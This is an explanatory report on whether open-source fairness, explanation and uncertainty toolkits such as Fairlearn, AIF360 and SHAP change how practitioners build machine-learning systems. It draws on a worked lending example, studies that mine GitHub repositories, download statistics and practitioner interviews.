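# Do open-source responsible AI toolkits change how practitioners build systems?

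## What the toolkits do and what would count as change

A responsible AI toolkit is a software library or dashboard that measures, explains or corrects a property of a machine-learning model, a program that learns from past records to make predictions about new cases. Some toolkits compare how a model treats different groups of people. Others score how much each input contributed to a prediction, or estimate how far a prediction can be trusted. Most of the well-known ones are free and open source, so anyone can download, inspect and build on the code. The toolkits are meant for practitioners, the people who build, test or manage machine-learning systems at work.

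Companies and universities have released many open-source responsible AI toolkits since about 2018, usually hoping that practitioners would build better systems with them. It is hard to tell from the software alone whether they do. A toolkit computes numbers about a model, but someone then has to choose which numbers matter and act on them. Before looking for evidence of change, it helps to see exactly what a toolkit computes and what it leaves to people.

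### Where the toolkits came from

The oldest parts of the toolkits are two explanation methods from the University of Washington. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which explains any model's predictions one at a time. They reasoned that people will not use a model they do not trust. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME and five other methods share one mathematical form, and proposed SHAP as the version with the best guarantees.

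Several fairness toolkits appeared in 2018. A group at the University of Chicago released Aequitas in May. In *Aequitas*, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) wrote that their main goal was to make bias audits standard, with data scientists auditing when they choose a model and policymakers auditing again before they accept one. Microsoft started Fairlearn the same month, and the project moved to independent, community governance in 2021. In *Fairlearn*, its maintainers Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) write that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee fairness. They want to help practitioners assess harms, compare remedies and make trade-offs, which may sometimes mean arguing against deploying a system at all. The Fairlearn community also says on the project's website that fairness is "about more than simply running lines of code".

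By October 2018 IBM had released AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), a toolkit with more than 71 metrics and nine correction algorithms (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, *AI Fairness 360*, 2018). Its developers wanted to move fairness algorithms from research into industry and give researchers a common framework for comparing them.

Google's What-If Tool is more of a dashboard than a library. In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) describe a screen where a user can change one applicant's income or sex and see how the prediction changes, with little or no code. They first intended it for journalists, activists and civil society groups. But users need a trained model and a dataset, and in practice the audience narrowed to people with some machine-learning experience.

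IBM later extended its series beyond fairness. In August 2019 it released AI Explainability 360, with eight explanation methods and a guide to choosing among them. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) argued that the guide was necessary because a rejected applicant, a regulator and a developer need different things explained. In *Uncertainty Quantification 360*, Ghosh, Liao and colleagues (2021) wrote that UQ360, a toolkit for uncertainty, aimed to make it common practice to measure and communicate how uncertain a model's predictions are.

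### One lender and three definitions of fairness

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a model treats two or more groups. Fairlearn's method is typical. It computes an ordinary performance measure, such as an error rate, separately for each group, then takes the difference or the ratio. Choosing the measure is the hard part. Bellamy and colleagues cite a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and see no metric that is best in every context.

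Suppose a lender uses a model to score applicants and approves everyone above a cutoff that is the same for both groups. Group A has 200 applicants, of whom 120 are creditworthy, meaning they would repay. The lender approves 110, of whom 100 are creditworthy. Group B has 100 applicants, of whom 50 are creditworthy. The lender approves 35, of whom 30 are creditworthy. Below, P(x | y) is the share of cases with y that also have x.

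- Demographic parity holds when both groups have the same approval rate: P(approved | A) = P(approved | B). Here the rates are 55% and 35%.
- Equalized odds holds when two rates match across the groups. One is the true-positive rate, P(approved | creditworthy), which is 83% for A and 60% for B. The other is the false-positive rate, P(approved | not creditworthy), which is 12.5% for A and 10% for B. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only the true-positive rates to match.
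- Predictive parity holds when an approval is equally reliable in both groups, so that P(creditworthy | approved) is the same. Statisticians know this share as precision. It is 91% for A and 86% for B.

The first two definitions follow *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), and the third follows *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017).

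Exact equality almost never occurs, so an auditor needs a tolerance. In Aequitas the user sets it, commonly to 0.8, after the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in US discrimination law. At that setting, B's figure divided by A's must fall between 0.8 and 1.25. The model fails on approval rates, where the ratio is 0.64, but passes on precision, where the ratio is 0.94.

The false discovery rate, which is one minus precision, is the share of approved applicants who will not repay. It is 9% in group A and 14% in group B, a ratio of 1.57, well outside the band. The lender therefore passes on precision but fails on the false discovery rate, even though the two measures contain the same information.

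Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. In the example, a lender could satisfy it by drawing 55 names from group B by lottery. They also point out that it can rule out a perfect model. A lender that approved exactly the creditworthy applicants would approve 60% of A and 50% of B, which violates parity. Chouldechova still sees a place for demographic parity in employment or admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions. It is also easier to check than the other two definitions, because approval rates are simple to observe, while the others depend on knowing who is creditworthy. A real lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can only estimate the creditworthiness of those it turns away.

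Could a better model satisfy all three? No, if the groups differ in how many of their members would repay. Even a perfect model would break demographic parity, as the 60% and 50% above show. A model that approves some people who will not repay runs into a second conflict, between equalized odds and predictive parity. Chouldechova ties the quantities together in one equation, where p is the share of the group that is creditworthy:

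false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true-positive rate

If both groups have A's precision of 91% and true-positive rate of 83%, the equation gives A, where p is 0.6, the false-positive rate of 12.5% that the lender already has. It gives B, where p is 0.5, a rate of 8.3%. Because p differs, equalizing the first two measures makes the false-positive rates unequal, and retraining can't change that. Chouldechova derived this result to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate for white defendants. Its developer replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Both were correct, because recorded reoffending was 51% among the black defendants and 39% among the white ones.

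Even the names of the metrics are unreliable. In the paper on Aequitas, demographic parity means that each group makes up an equal share of the people selected. In this example, that would require as many approvals for B as for A, although B has half as many applicants. Wexler and colleagues define "equal opportunity" by the share of positive predictions that are correct, which is predictive parity. They cite Hardt and colleagues for the definition, so this may be a slip of wording. Either way, a practitioner who compares two toolkits by the names of their metrics may be comparing different things.

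### Changing the model to close a gap

A mitigation is a change to the data, the training or the outputs that aims to shrink a measured gap. Before training, a practitioner can alter the records. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, reweighing, which gives each combination of group and outcome its own weight so that the model learns from more balanced data. During training, the practitioner can limit how much error rates may differ between groups and find the most accurate model within that limit. A variant trains a second model to guess each person's group from the first model's predictions, and penalizes the first model when the second guesses correctly.

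Methods applied after training leave the model unchanged and adjust how its scores become decisions. Hardt and colleagues proposed the best-known version, which sets a separate cutoff for each group. Fairlearn and the What-If Tool can both search for such cutoffs automatically. The method needs no retraining, so it suits a lender that bought its model from a vendor, but the lender must know each applicant's group when deciding.

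The lender keeps A's cutoff where it was and lowers B's until it approves 50 of the 100 applicants, 41 of them creditworthy.

| Measure | Group A | Group B, shared cutoff | Ratio B/A | Group B, lower cutoff | Ratio B/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 55% | 35% | 0.64 | 50% | 0.91 |
| True-positive rate | 83% | 60% | 0.72 | 82% | 0.98 |
| False-positive rate | 12.5% | 10% | 0.80 | 18% | 1.44 |
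| Precision | 91% | 86% | 0.94 | 82% | 0.90 |

Approval rates and true-positive rates are now well inside the band. False-positive rates, which were barely inside it before, now fall outside, as the gap grows from 2.5 points to 5.5 and changes direction. A summary figure such as AIF360's "average odds difference", the mean of the gaps in false-positive and true-positive rates, can hide this. Calculated as B's rates minus A's, it moves from about −13 points to about +2. That looks like a near-complete repair because a positive gap in one rate partly cancels a negative gap in the other.

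The new cutoff may also be illegal. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), a legal analysis, likens separate credit-score thresholds to the race-based point adjustments that the US Supreme Court found problematic in *Gratz*, a university admissions case. For hiring, *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) treats altering cutoff scores by race or gender as an explicit violation of Title VII, the US employment discrimination statute. In lending, the legal limits also apply to the model itself. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found that risk estimates that accounted for race and gender would remove the pricing gaps between equally creditworthy groups, but noted that fair lending law forbids such estimates.

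US law on the gap in approvals is changing. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule that ends its use of disparate impact, the statistical test for unintended bias, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Creditors still face the test under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. In October, two organizations sued to restore the old protections, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

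The toolkit can fill in the table, but a person has to decide whether to use the lower cutoff. Under it, 15 more people in group B get loans, of whom 11 will repay and 4 will default. Saleiro and colleagues suggest worrying most about wrongful refusals when a decision provides help, and about wrongful selections when it punishes. A loan seems like help, though perhaps not to the 4 who default and damage their credit records. Someone at the lender has to weigh those 4 against the 11, ask counsel about the cutoff, and take responsibility for the choice.

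### What explanation and uncertainty tools return

LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by giving each input a score. LIME makes many altered copies of the case with some inputs switched off, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple linear formula that gives most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula holds only for cases close to the original, and its few largest weights are the explanation. For a patient whom a model labels as having flu, the list might show sneezing and headache counting in favor and the absence of fatigue counting against. SHAP's scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. It calculates each input's score by averaging over every order in which the inputs could enter the calculation. If the average applicant has a predicted chance of repayment of 0.60 and this one has 0.42, SHAP might assign −0.15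 to missed payments, −0.10 to income and +0.07 to years in the job, which sum to the difference of −0.18. The scores describe the model, not the causes of repayment, and readers easily confuse the two. AI Explainability 360 contains both methods, along with others that return, for example, a short set of rules for the whole model, similar past cases, or the smallest change that would have reversed a decision.

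An uncertainty tool estimates how uncertain a prediction is. For a yes-or-no question it returns a confidence score, and for a quantity it returns a range, such as a probable loss of $1,500 to $9,000 if a borrower defaults. UQ360 can build these estimates into a new model or fit a second model on top of an existing one to estimate where the first goes wrong. It also includes checks on whether the estimates are reliable. If only 70% of actual losses fall inside ranges meant to contain 90% of them, the ranges are too narrow to rely on. Since a range wide enough to cover anything would pass that check, the toolkit also measures average width. Ghosh and colleagues hope that developers will also use the results to diagnose problems, because uncertainty that stems from the model may call for more data, while uncertainty in the data may call for a better way of representing it. As with the fairness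 table, though, the software only reports the number, and the lender decides whether a wide range sends an application to a human reviewer or makes no difference.

### Five levels of change

If a data scientist at the lender comes across one of these toolkits, the effects could reach any of five levels, each further from the software than the one before.

1. Awareness. The data scientist knows that the toolkit exists and roughly what it is for. A survey can establish this. A star on GitHub, the site where much open-source code lives, is a weak hint of it.
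2. Use. The data scientist has run it on a model. The evidence is code that calls the library, or an observer who watched. Public code needs careful reading here: Das and colleagues started from 1,885 candidate projects on GitHub and ended with 204 that truly used one of 13 fairness libraries.
3. Routine. The check runs whenever the lender retrains the model, whoever happens to be on the team. That takes evidence over time, such as repeated runs in the project's history or a test that blocks a release when it fails.
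4. Decision. The lender builds or releases something different. It moves a cutoff, drops an input, gathers more records on group B or shelves the model. A before-and-after record is not enough, because the lender might have done the same without the toolkit. There has to be a comparison with similar teams that lacked it, or at the very least documents from the time that show which number prompted the change.
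5. Outcome. Applicants fare differently. Showing this takes approvals and repayments by group from the live system, over a period long enough for loans to go bad, and again some estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

A case need not go through these in order. A team can find a fault in one afternoon with a dashboard and change a decision without ever making the tool part of its routine, or use the tool routinely for years without changing any decision. Compliance signaling occurs when a company keeps running or citing a tool to show others that it has met a duty, with no effect on the system. This is hard to identify because an audit that changes nothing may simply have found nothing wrong, so the most informative evidence is what a company did after a bad result.

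Evidence from different levels often appears together, but a large number at one level doesn't establish anything about the next. In *AI Explainability 360*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) reviewed the toolkit's impact two years after releasing it and reported 923 GitHub stars and 26,218 downloads. They also credited the toolkit with helping a chip manufacturer raise its output of usable wafers by 1.3%. The stars and downloads are evidence of awareness and, loosely, of use. The increase in usable wafers is an outcome, but for a factory's yield rather than for people whom a model might treat unfairly.

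The toolkits' makers also aimed at different levels. Saleiro and colleagues wanted to establish a routine, while Weerts and colleagues want better decisions, including the decision not to deploy. Bellamy and colleagues wanted to move algorithms from research into industry, and AIF360 could achieve that without borrowers noticing any difference. It seems fair to judge each toolkit by its stated purpose, but the public case for this software rests mostly on the last two levels.

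A toolkit's usability, meaning whether people can work it, is also distinct from its effectiveness, meaning whether it causes the change it was built to bring about. Most studies in which researchers watch people use toolkits are about usability. Wexler and colleagues spent 15 months on such studies while designing the What-If Tool. They had coworkers load their own models, asked them to think aloud, and interviewed them after two to three weeks of daily work. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, likewise asked eleven practitioners to talk through their first attempts with Fairlearn and AIF360. Researchers can learn from such studies where people get stuck, but without a comparison group they cannot establish that anyone built a fairer model because of the toolkit.

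A toolkit can be usable without being effective, or the reverse. The lender's analyst may produce the table above in ten minutes, file it, and leave the cutoff alone. A specialist at another lender may struggle with a badly documented library for a week and then persuade the board to withdraw a model. Usability still matters, because a tool that nobody can operate will not change much. The clearest evidence of effectiveness would come from an experiment that gives the toolkit to some teams at random and compares what all of them build. The experimenter would still have to choose a measure in advance, because the lender's lower cutoff for group B improves the ratio of approval rates but widens the gap in false-positive rates.

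## What public code and download counts show

Practitioners usually have to write code to use a toolkit, and some of that code is public, so researchers can look for use directly instead of asking people about it. They do this through repository mining, the automated study of public code and its history of changes. A repository is a project's folder of code on a site such as GitHub. A commit is one saved change to it, with a date and usually a short message. From the commits, a researcher can work out when a team first called a fairness metric, whether it later added a mitigation, and when it removed either one. This is good evidence that a team used a toolkit, but weaker evidence that the toolkit became part of its routine work.

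### From 1,096 repositories to 20

In *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, Cannavale, Voria and colleagues (2025) first listed the functions in seven fairness toolkits, including AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas, and labeled each function as measuring or correcting unfairness. They left out the What-If Tool because people mostly use it through a visual interface instead of calling it from code. In March 2025 they searched GitHub for Python files and notebooks (documents that mix code with text and results) that import any of the seven toolkits, and found 1,096 repositories.

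Two of the researchers then sorted all 1,096 repositories by hand. They counted 275 replication packages, which reproduce the experiments in a published paper, and 258 repositories of course material, tutorials and university experiments. Another 115 were fairness tools themselves. They could not classify 197, because the description was missing, not in English or too vague. Only 31 were applied projects, in which someone was developing or using a particular model for a practical purpose. The researchers dropped 11 of these, leaving 20. Most of the 11 were copies of other projects, and in two the toolkit appeared only in documentation.

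In the latest version of those 20 projects, the researchers' program found 106 calls to a toolkit, of which 99 measured unfairness and 7 mitigated it. Two sets of metrics, one from Fairlearn and one from AIF360, made up 77 of the calls. The projects' histories show that developers tended to add metrics early, often in the first commit, and kept them for a median of about 620 days. They added mitigation in only four projects, one to two years after the metrics, and kept it for a median of 140 days. They rarely edited either kind of code. Cannavale and colleagues call this a "set-and-forget" pattern and conclude that developers treat fairness as something to check once, even though it can drift as data and models change.

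Of the 128 commits that added, removed or altered toolkit code, fewer than 5% had messages containing a word such as "debias" or "reweight". Developers seldom explained in these messages why they had picked a metric or a threshold. One typical message is "Add files via upload". The messages contain very little evidence of teams changing a model because of a bad result.

### How much 20 projects can support

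Of the 1,096 repositories that import a toolkit, 31 (2.8%) are applied projects. This is not an adoption rate, because every repository in the sample already imported a toolkit. To measure adoption, a researcher would have to start from projects that make predictions about people, chosen without regard to toolkits, and count how many use one. Cannavale and colleagues cite GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 public AI projects in 2024, and 1,096 is under 1% of that total. The comparison is rough, since many of those projects have no groups of people to compare. Adoption in public code is probably low, but nobody has measured the rate.

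Some of the 20 projects also look like group assignments for a university course. Cannavale and colleagues publish the name, dates and star count of each project. Nineteen have two stars or fewer. Ten began and ended between September and December 2024, about the length of a university term, and two of those have "IE7374" in their names, one of them alongside "Fall2024-G9". A bias check may simply have been one of the assignment's requirements. If so, part of the set-and-forget pattern comes from students handing in their work and moving on.

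The exception is KServe, a platform for running models in production, which has 4,099 stars and accounts for almost a third of the commits in the sample. Its fairness code is presumably there for users to check their own models, rather than for a team to check a model it has built. But counting repositories can also understate a toolkit's reach, because a platform that may make the toolkit available to thousands of teams counts the same as a student's notebook.

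The dates also cast doubt on the median of 620 days. Half of the projects lasted about ten weeks or less from first commit to last, and only KServe ran longer than 603 days. Code can't be in use for longer than its project, so 620 days does not describe a typical project here. KServe may supply much of the long-lived code, or the calculation may have kept counting days after commits stopped. The stated rule, that a call nobody removed lasts until "the last analyzed commit", is consistent with either explanation.

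The comparison with mitigation has a separate problem because code added later can be observed for less time. Suppose a team adds a metric in January 2023 and a mitigation in October 2024, and both are still in place when the record stops in March 2025. The metric's recorded lifetime is 26 months and the mitigation's is 5. Survival analysis accounts for this by treating an unfinished lifetime as "at least this long", but Cannavale and colleagues report medians without this adjustment.

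Actual deletions are better evidence. The researchers report that developers removed two mitigation functions within a month of adding them, and only two metric functions at any point, although metrics were far more common. This looks like developers trying a mitigation and dropping it, but there are only two such cases.

The ratio of 99 calls to 7 also doesn't show how often developers tried to fix something, because someone who applies one mitigation may well call several metrics before and after it. Of the 20 projects, 4 had tried mitigation at some point. The search will also have missed some mitigation, because the program looked for functions by their original names and missed any that a developer had renamed on import. The researchers give the example of an AIF360 mitigation shortened to "AD". The program also could not detect repairs made without a toolkit, such as the lender in the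 earlier example lowering group B's cutoff with one line of ordinary code.

Code that nobody edits may still be in regular use. A check that runs every time a team retrains its model should not need much editing, and a repository's history records when the code changed, not when it ran. Cannavale and colleagues acknowledge that a toolkit might sit in a project for years and rarely run, but it might equally run every night.

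Two findings are still reasonably well supported. Most of the classifiable public code that imports a fairness toolkit belongs to research, teaching or tool-building, and developers in the few applied projects mostly used the toolkits to measure fairness.

### A second count, with more mitigation

Das and colleagues also searched GitHub in March 2025 and kept 204 repositories, in which they identified 17 kinds of use. Most of the repositories (144) were again learning material that taught or explored fairness libraries, and the other 60 addressed what the researchers call real-world problems. These 60 show that people have at least tried the toolkits on problems where unfair treatment would matter. The most common uses among them were credit approval and services that monitor models, and others covered hospital stays, restaurant inspections, corruption in public procurement, and patients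 who drop out of HIV care.

But developers who used a library did not always measure fairness with it. Of the 60 real-world repositories, 50 relied on what Das and colleagues call utility metrics, which are supporting figures, such as the number of false positives, that a developer can build into a fairness check. Only 10 directly applied a ready-made metric for comparing groups, and none used one for individuals or for subgroups such as older women. One of the 204 repositories used Google's Fairness Indicators library only to convert a data file, which the researchers note has no bearing on fairness.

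Das and colleagues found that 44.8% of the mitigation methods developers used worked during training, 37.9% changed the data, and 17.2% changed the outputs. These are shares of the mitigation used, not of all developers, so they don't necessarily conflict with the other study's count of 7 mitigation calls out of 106. The paper doesn't state how many repositories used mitigation, but its breakdown of them by type of activity (68.2%, 22.7% and 9%) matches 15, 5 and 2 out of 22. That would mean 22 of the 60 real-world repositories, or 37%, used mitigation. Another table in the paper has higher counts for each method, so the exact share of each is uncertain, though training-time methods are still the most common.

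The comparison is then between 37% of 60 projects and 20% of 20. Three more mitigating projects in the smaller sample would erase the gap, so chance could explain much of it. The choice of projects probably explains some of the rest:

- Das and colleagues kept some research code and general development frameworks in their real-world group. One repository they quote at length applies several corrections to five types of credit-scoring model, apparently to compare them. Cannavale and colleagues tried to exclude work of that kind.
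- Das and colleagues dropped real-world projects with a single contributor, and so probably lost many of the slighter ones.
- Their list of libraries includes EthicML, which is meant for researchers and offers a long menu of mitigation methods.

The programs that read the code differed too. Das and colleagues' program could follow renamed functions but skipped notebooks, while the other read notebooks but couldn't follow renamed functions. People tend to use notebooks to explore data, which involves a lot of measuring. Each of these choices would push the results in the direction observed. The larger difficulty is that a mitigation in a repository may never have reached a live system.

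Das and colleagues also report that the number of repositories using these libraries has grown, in both real-world projects and teaching. They caution that the total number of machine-learning repositories has grown too, so the share using a fairness library may not have risen. Their graphs of how metrics and mitigations spread over time use older data than the rest of the study, from code they collected from 78 repositories in October 2022.

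The same researchers analyzed 989 issues (bug reports, questions and requests) and 3,223 comments on them from the libraries' own GitHub pages. They grouped these texts with topic modeling, which finds words that tend to occur together. A third of the 4,212 texts concerned the use of datasets, and a fifth asked for opinions, such as which metric suits a situation. They conclude that developers have a poor grasp of what fairness means in a given context.

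That may be true, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. More than half of the texts come from Fairlearn alone, and in many of those the library's developers are debating what to build next. The phrase "lots of troubleshooting issues" also appears in the paper's abstract, though troubleshooting makes up only 1% of the discussion by the paper's own count. The questions about choosing metrics are stronger evidence, because no toolkit can answer them for its users.

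### How long the toolkits stay maintained

A fairness check can become routine only if the library behind it keeps working. Python and its packages change constantly, so a library that nobody updates will eventually fail to install or give errors.

In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) studied fairness tools themselves rather than the projects that use them. They report that 53% of the tool projects became inactive within their first three years. At the time of the study, 32.2% were active, 62.7% were inactive, and the owners of the remaining 5.1% had made them read-only. The researchers counted a project as active if it had at least one commit in the previous six months. They labeled the tools using a classifier trained on about 1,000 other GitHub repositories of known status, so some labels may be wrong. The paper also gives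 the number of tools as 50 in the abstract and 61 or 62 in the body, so the percentages should be treated as approximate.

It is hard to know whether 53% is high, because Mim and colleagues have no comparison group, such as other research software. About 40% of the tools came from universities, and most of the tools in the study accompany a research article. A researcher who publishes code with a paper may never have planned to maintain it. Tools from companies and other non-academic organizations were steadier. Some of the recent growth was in tools for testing language models, such as Giskard and LangTest, so part of the decline may be due to attention shifting to newer kinds of AI.

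Of the two best-known fairness toolkits, only Fairlearn still gets regular releases. Weerts and colleagues have released at least one version of it every year since 2021, including 0.13.0 in October 2025 and 0.14.0 in June 2026. IBM's AIF360 has had no release since version 0.6.1 in April 2024, according to the release history in piwheels' *aif360*. That was still the current version in May 2026 on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages. The PyPI description of AIF360 reads "still in development".

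Work on AIF360's code continued for a while after the last release. Ecosyste.ms' *Topic*, a listing from July 2025, dates the latest change to seven months earlier, which would narrowly fail the six-month test for an active project. Aequitas had last changed two months before the listing. AIF360 still had far more stars, with 2,598 to 723 for Aequitas. Fairlearn had 2,110 stars in an Ecosyste.ms record from April 2026. People rarely take a star back, so these totals are weak evidence of current use.

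### Why downloads are a poor count of users

Unlike repository mining, download counts include private users, because an analyst at a bank may install a package from the same index as a student. Several services republish PyPI's download logs. Recent figures for SHAP appear in pypilb.vercel.app's *shap*, and figures from a year earlier appear in ClickHouse's *shap*. Cloudsmith's *aif360*, code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* and Ecosyste.ms' *fairness-indicators* cover the fairness toolkits, and Ecosyste.ms' *aix360* covers IBM's explanation toolkit.

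| Toolkit | Downloads | Period | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 12.3 million | 30 days, May 2026 | pypilb.vercel.app |
| SHAP | 7.5 million | one month, May 2025 | ClickHouse |
| Fairlearn | 157,991 | one month, probably 2024 | code.gouv.fr |
| AIF360 | 8,384 | one week, March 2026 | Cloudsmith |
| Fairness Indicators | 2,085 | one month, April 2025 | Ecosyste.ms |
| AI Explainability 360 | 873 | one month, May 2024 | Ecosyste.ms |

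Comparable counts are not available for Aequitas and UQ360. The Fairlearn figure is old, although the French government's site still labels it "last month". A copy of the page from November 2025 has the same number, and neither that copy nor the later one lists any release since October 2024.

AIF360's weekly rate works out to about 36,000 downloads a month, so SHAP's count is more than 300 times higher. Some of that gap surely reflects wider use, because SHAP works on almost any model, including one that predicts machine failures, and needs no data on sex or race. SHAP is also actively developed. It went from version 0.47.2 in May 2025 to 0.51.0 a year later, the version in CERN's *shap 0.51.0*. But the download counts don't show that SHAP has 300 times as many users, or that its users grew by 64% in a year.

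Download counts don't show how many people use a toolkit, mainly because machines do most of the installing. Many software teams use continuous integration, a system that tests every change to the code on a fresh virtual computer. For each test, the system installs all the packages the project needs, then deletes the virtual computer afterwards. A team that makes 20 changes a day and tests each on three versions of Python can produce 1,260 downloads in a month of 21 working days, even if nobody on the team has looked at a SHAP score. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to fairlearn* notes that its counts may include such traffic.

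Programmers also install packages indirectly. Installing a library that requires SHAP, for example, installs SHAP too. Project templates can have a similar effect. Gabarit, a starter kit for data-science projects from France Travail, the French public employment agency, is among the few repositories that code.gouv.fr lists as using Fairlearn. Someone who starts from such a kit may end up with a fairness library without having decided to use one.

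Mirrors, which are complete copies of the package index, inflate the numbers further. According to PyPI Stats, a mirror fetches each new release of every package, so downloads jump on release days whether or not anyone wants the new version. This inflation matters most for small packages. A few hundred mirror downloads would barely change SHAP's total but could be a large part of AI Explainability 360's 873.

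Other practices lower the counts. A programmer's computer keeps a copy of each package it downloads, so the next installation may not use the public index. A bank with an internal mirror may download Fairlearn once and distribute it to 200 analysts. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls download counts "highly inaccurate" for reasons like these, and PyPI does not display them.

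Anaconda's *aif360* lists 33,200 total downloads of AIF360 through conda, an alternative installer popular with data scientists. Adding the counts from different channels together would still not give a number of people. The counts are probably enough to show that SHAP is in much wider circulation than the fairness toolkits, and that AIF360 is still installed thousands of times each week, two years after its last release. Old teaching material could account for a good part of those installations, given how many of the public repositories are courses and replications.

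### What private code could hide

The models that decide on loans, job applications and insurance claims are mostly in private repositories. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether their findings would hold there. It isn't obvious whether public code overstates or understates toolkit use.

Private use could well be heavier. Unlike the author of a public hobby project, a lender has regulators, lawyers and a reputation to think about. Some practitioners also report in interviews that use is rising. A company may also have written its own checks. Cannavale and colleagues suggest that practitioners may prefer to build these with general-purpose tools they already know, in which case even a full search of a company's code for Fairlearn or AIF360 would find nothing.

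Many public repositories belong to people who chose to study fairness for a thesis, a course or a paper. Ordinary developers under deadline may care less about it. If so, public code overstates how often teams that find a fairness gap try to mitigate it.

Private records could also show the results of fairness checks and how a company responded to them, which code alone can't. Suppose the lender runs a fairness check every time it retrains its model. Its test logs would have the date and result of each run. If the ratio of approval rates fell to 0.64 and the check blocked a release, the lender would have a record of that and of whether someone retrained the model, moved the cutoff or overrode the warning. A company could publish how many models it checked in a year, how many failed and what it did with those, without revealing any code.

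## What practitioners report in interviews and surveys

Researchers who cannot read a company's private code can still question the people who write it. They can ask a data scientist at a bank, for example, whether a fairness check runs at all and what happened the last time it failed. But the answers are self-reports, and people who agree to discuss fairness at work probably care about it more than their colleagues do. They may also describe their team's practice as a little better than it is. Interviews and surveys are therefore good evidence of whether practitioners know about the toolkits and reasonable evidence of whether they use them, but they show only how people remember and explain their decisions.

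### Practice in 2018, when the toolkits were new

The best early account is *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then anonymously surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the same problems were. The paper appeared in December 2018, about three months after IBM released AIF360, so it describes practice when hardly any toolkits were in use.

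In the main round, the interviewers asked people to recall times when their team had found a fairness problem and how they had handled it. They then asked what each person would have wanted to know at that moment from a magical oracle that could answer anything. They hoped this would keep people from limiting their wishes to tools they thought were possible.

Only 21% of survey respondents said their team prioritized fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36% said "not at all". Most interviewees got no reward at work for their efforts and often did the work on their own time. Teams tended to learn of serious problems from customer complaints or bad press.

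The survey also asked about routine practice, but only of the 26% of respondents (about 69 people) whose earlier answers made the questions relevant. Of these, 20% (about 14 people) said it was very or extremely accurate that their team ran automated fairness tests, and 23% (about 16 people) said the same about having fairness metrics. This is a small sample, but there is no better baseline for the third of the five levels.

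About a fifth of respondents worked on teams that had tried to fix a fairness problem. Of these, 73% had tried collecting more training data, which was the most common remedy. One interviewed team's image captioner often labeled female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional". This changed what users saw without a mitigation algorithm, so it would not appear in a count of calls to a toolkit's mitigation functions.

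Holstein and colleagues also found that many teams lacked the data on people's groups that every metric in the lender example requires, and a library of metrics cannot supply it. Companies that serve US schools, for instance, are usually not allowed to collect such data on individual pupils. To audit its model, a team working on automated hiring built a program that guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but the team decided the guesses were too unreliable to use.

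Some interviewees wanted metrics mainly to convince colleagues that a problem existed. A product manager for a translation system said that a hundred examples of the same fault would make it much easier to get people to accept the problem and solve it. This is one way that using a toolkit could plausibly influence a team's decisions.

Holstein and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and sought out teams whose products had been in the news for bias. Some people declined because they feared their company's name would reach the press. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may be unusually motivated. If so, fairness had an even lower priority in the industry as a whole than in the sample.

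### The trend in 161 studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments, so the review mostly reflects what practitioners have told researchers.

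According to the review, studies before 2022 consistently found that practitioners knew little about toolkits such as Fairlearn, AIF360 and the What-If Tool. Many had never heard of the toolkits until a researcher showed them one. In studies since 2023, practitioners use the toolkits in their daily work and adapt them. Some customize SHAP and LIME explanations to highlight the inputs that matter to their audience.

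Deng and colleagues describe a similar change in the work around the tools. In the early studies, fairness testing usually happened because one person pushed for it or because of a public incident. Later studies describe in-house procedures and jobs with "responsible AI" in the title. Some practitioners have documentation among their performance targets, whereas the volunteers of 2018 were not rewarded for their work.

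The review's evidence on fairness checklists, lists of questions a team works through during a project, follows the same pattern. In a 2024 study by Michael Madaio and colleagues, data scientists and product managers rewrote checklist items and fitted them into their existing workflows. The review contrasts this with a 2020 study, also led by Madaio, which it treats as evidence that teams had rarely used checklists day to day. Some of the difference may come from what the researchers asked people to do, since practitioners in the earlier study helped design a checklist, while the later study looked at how they adapted one.

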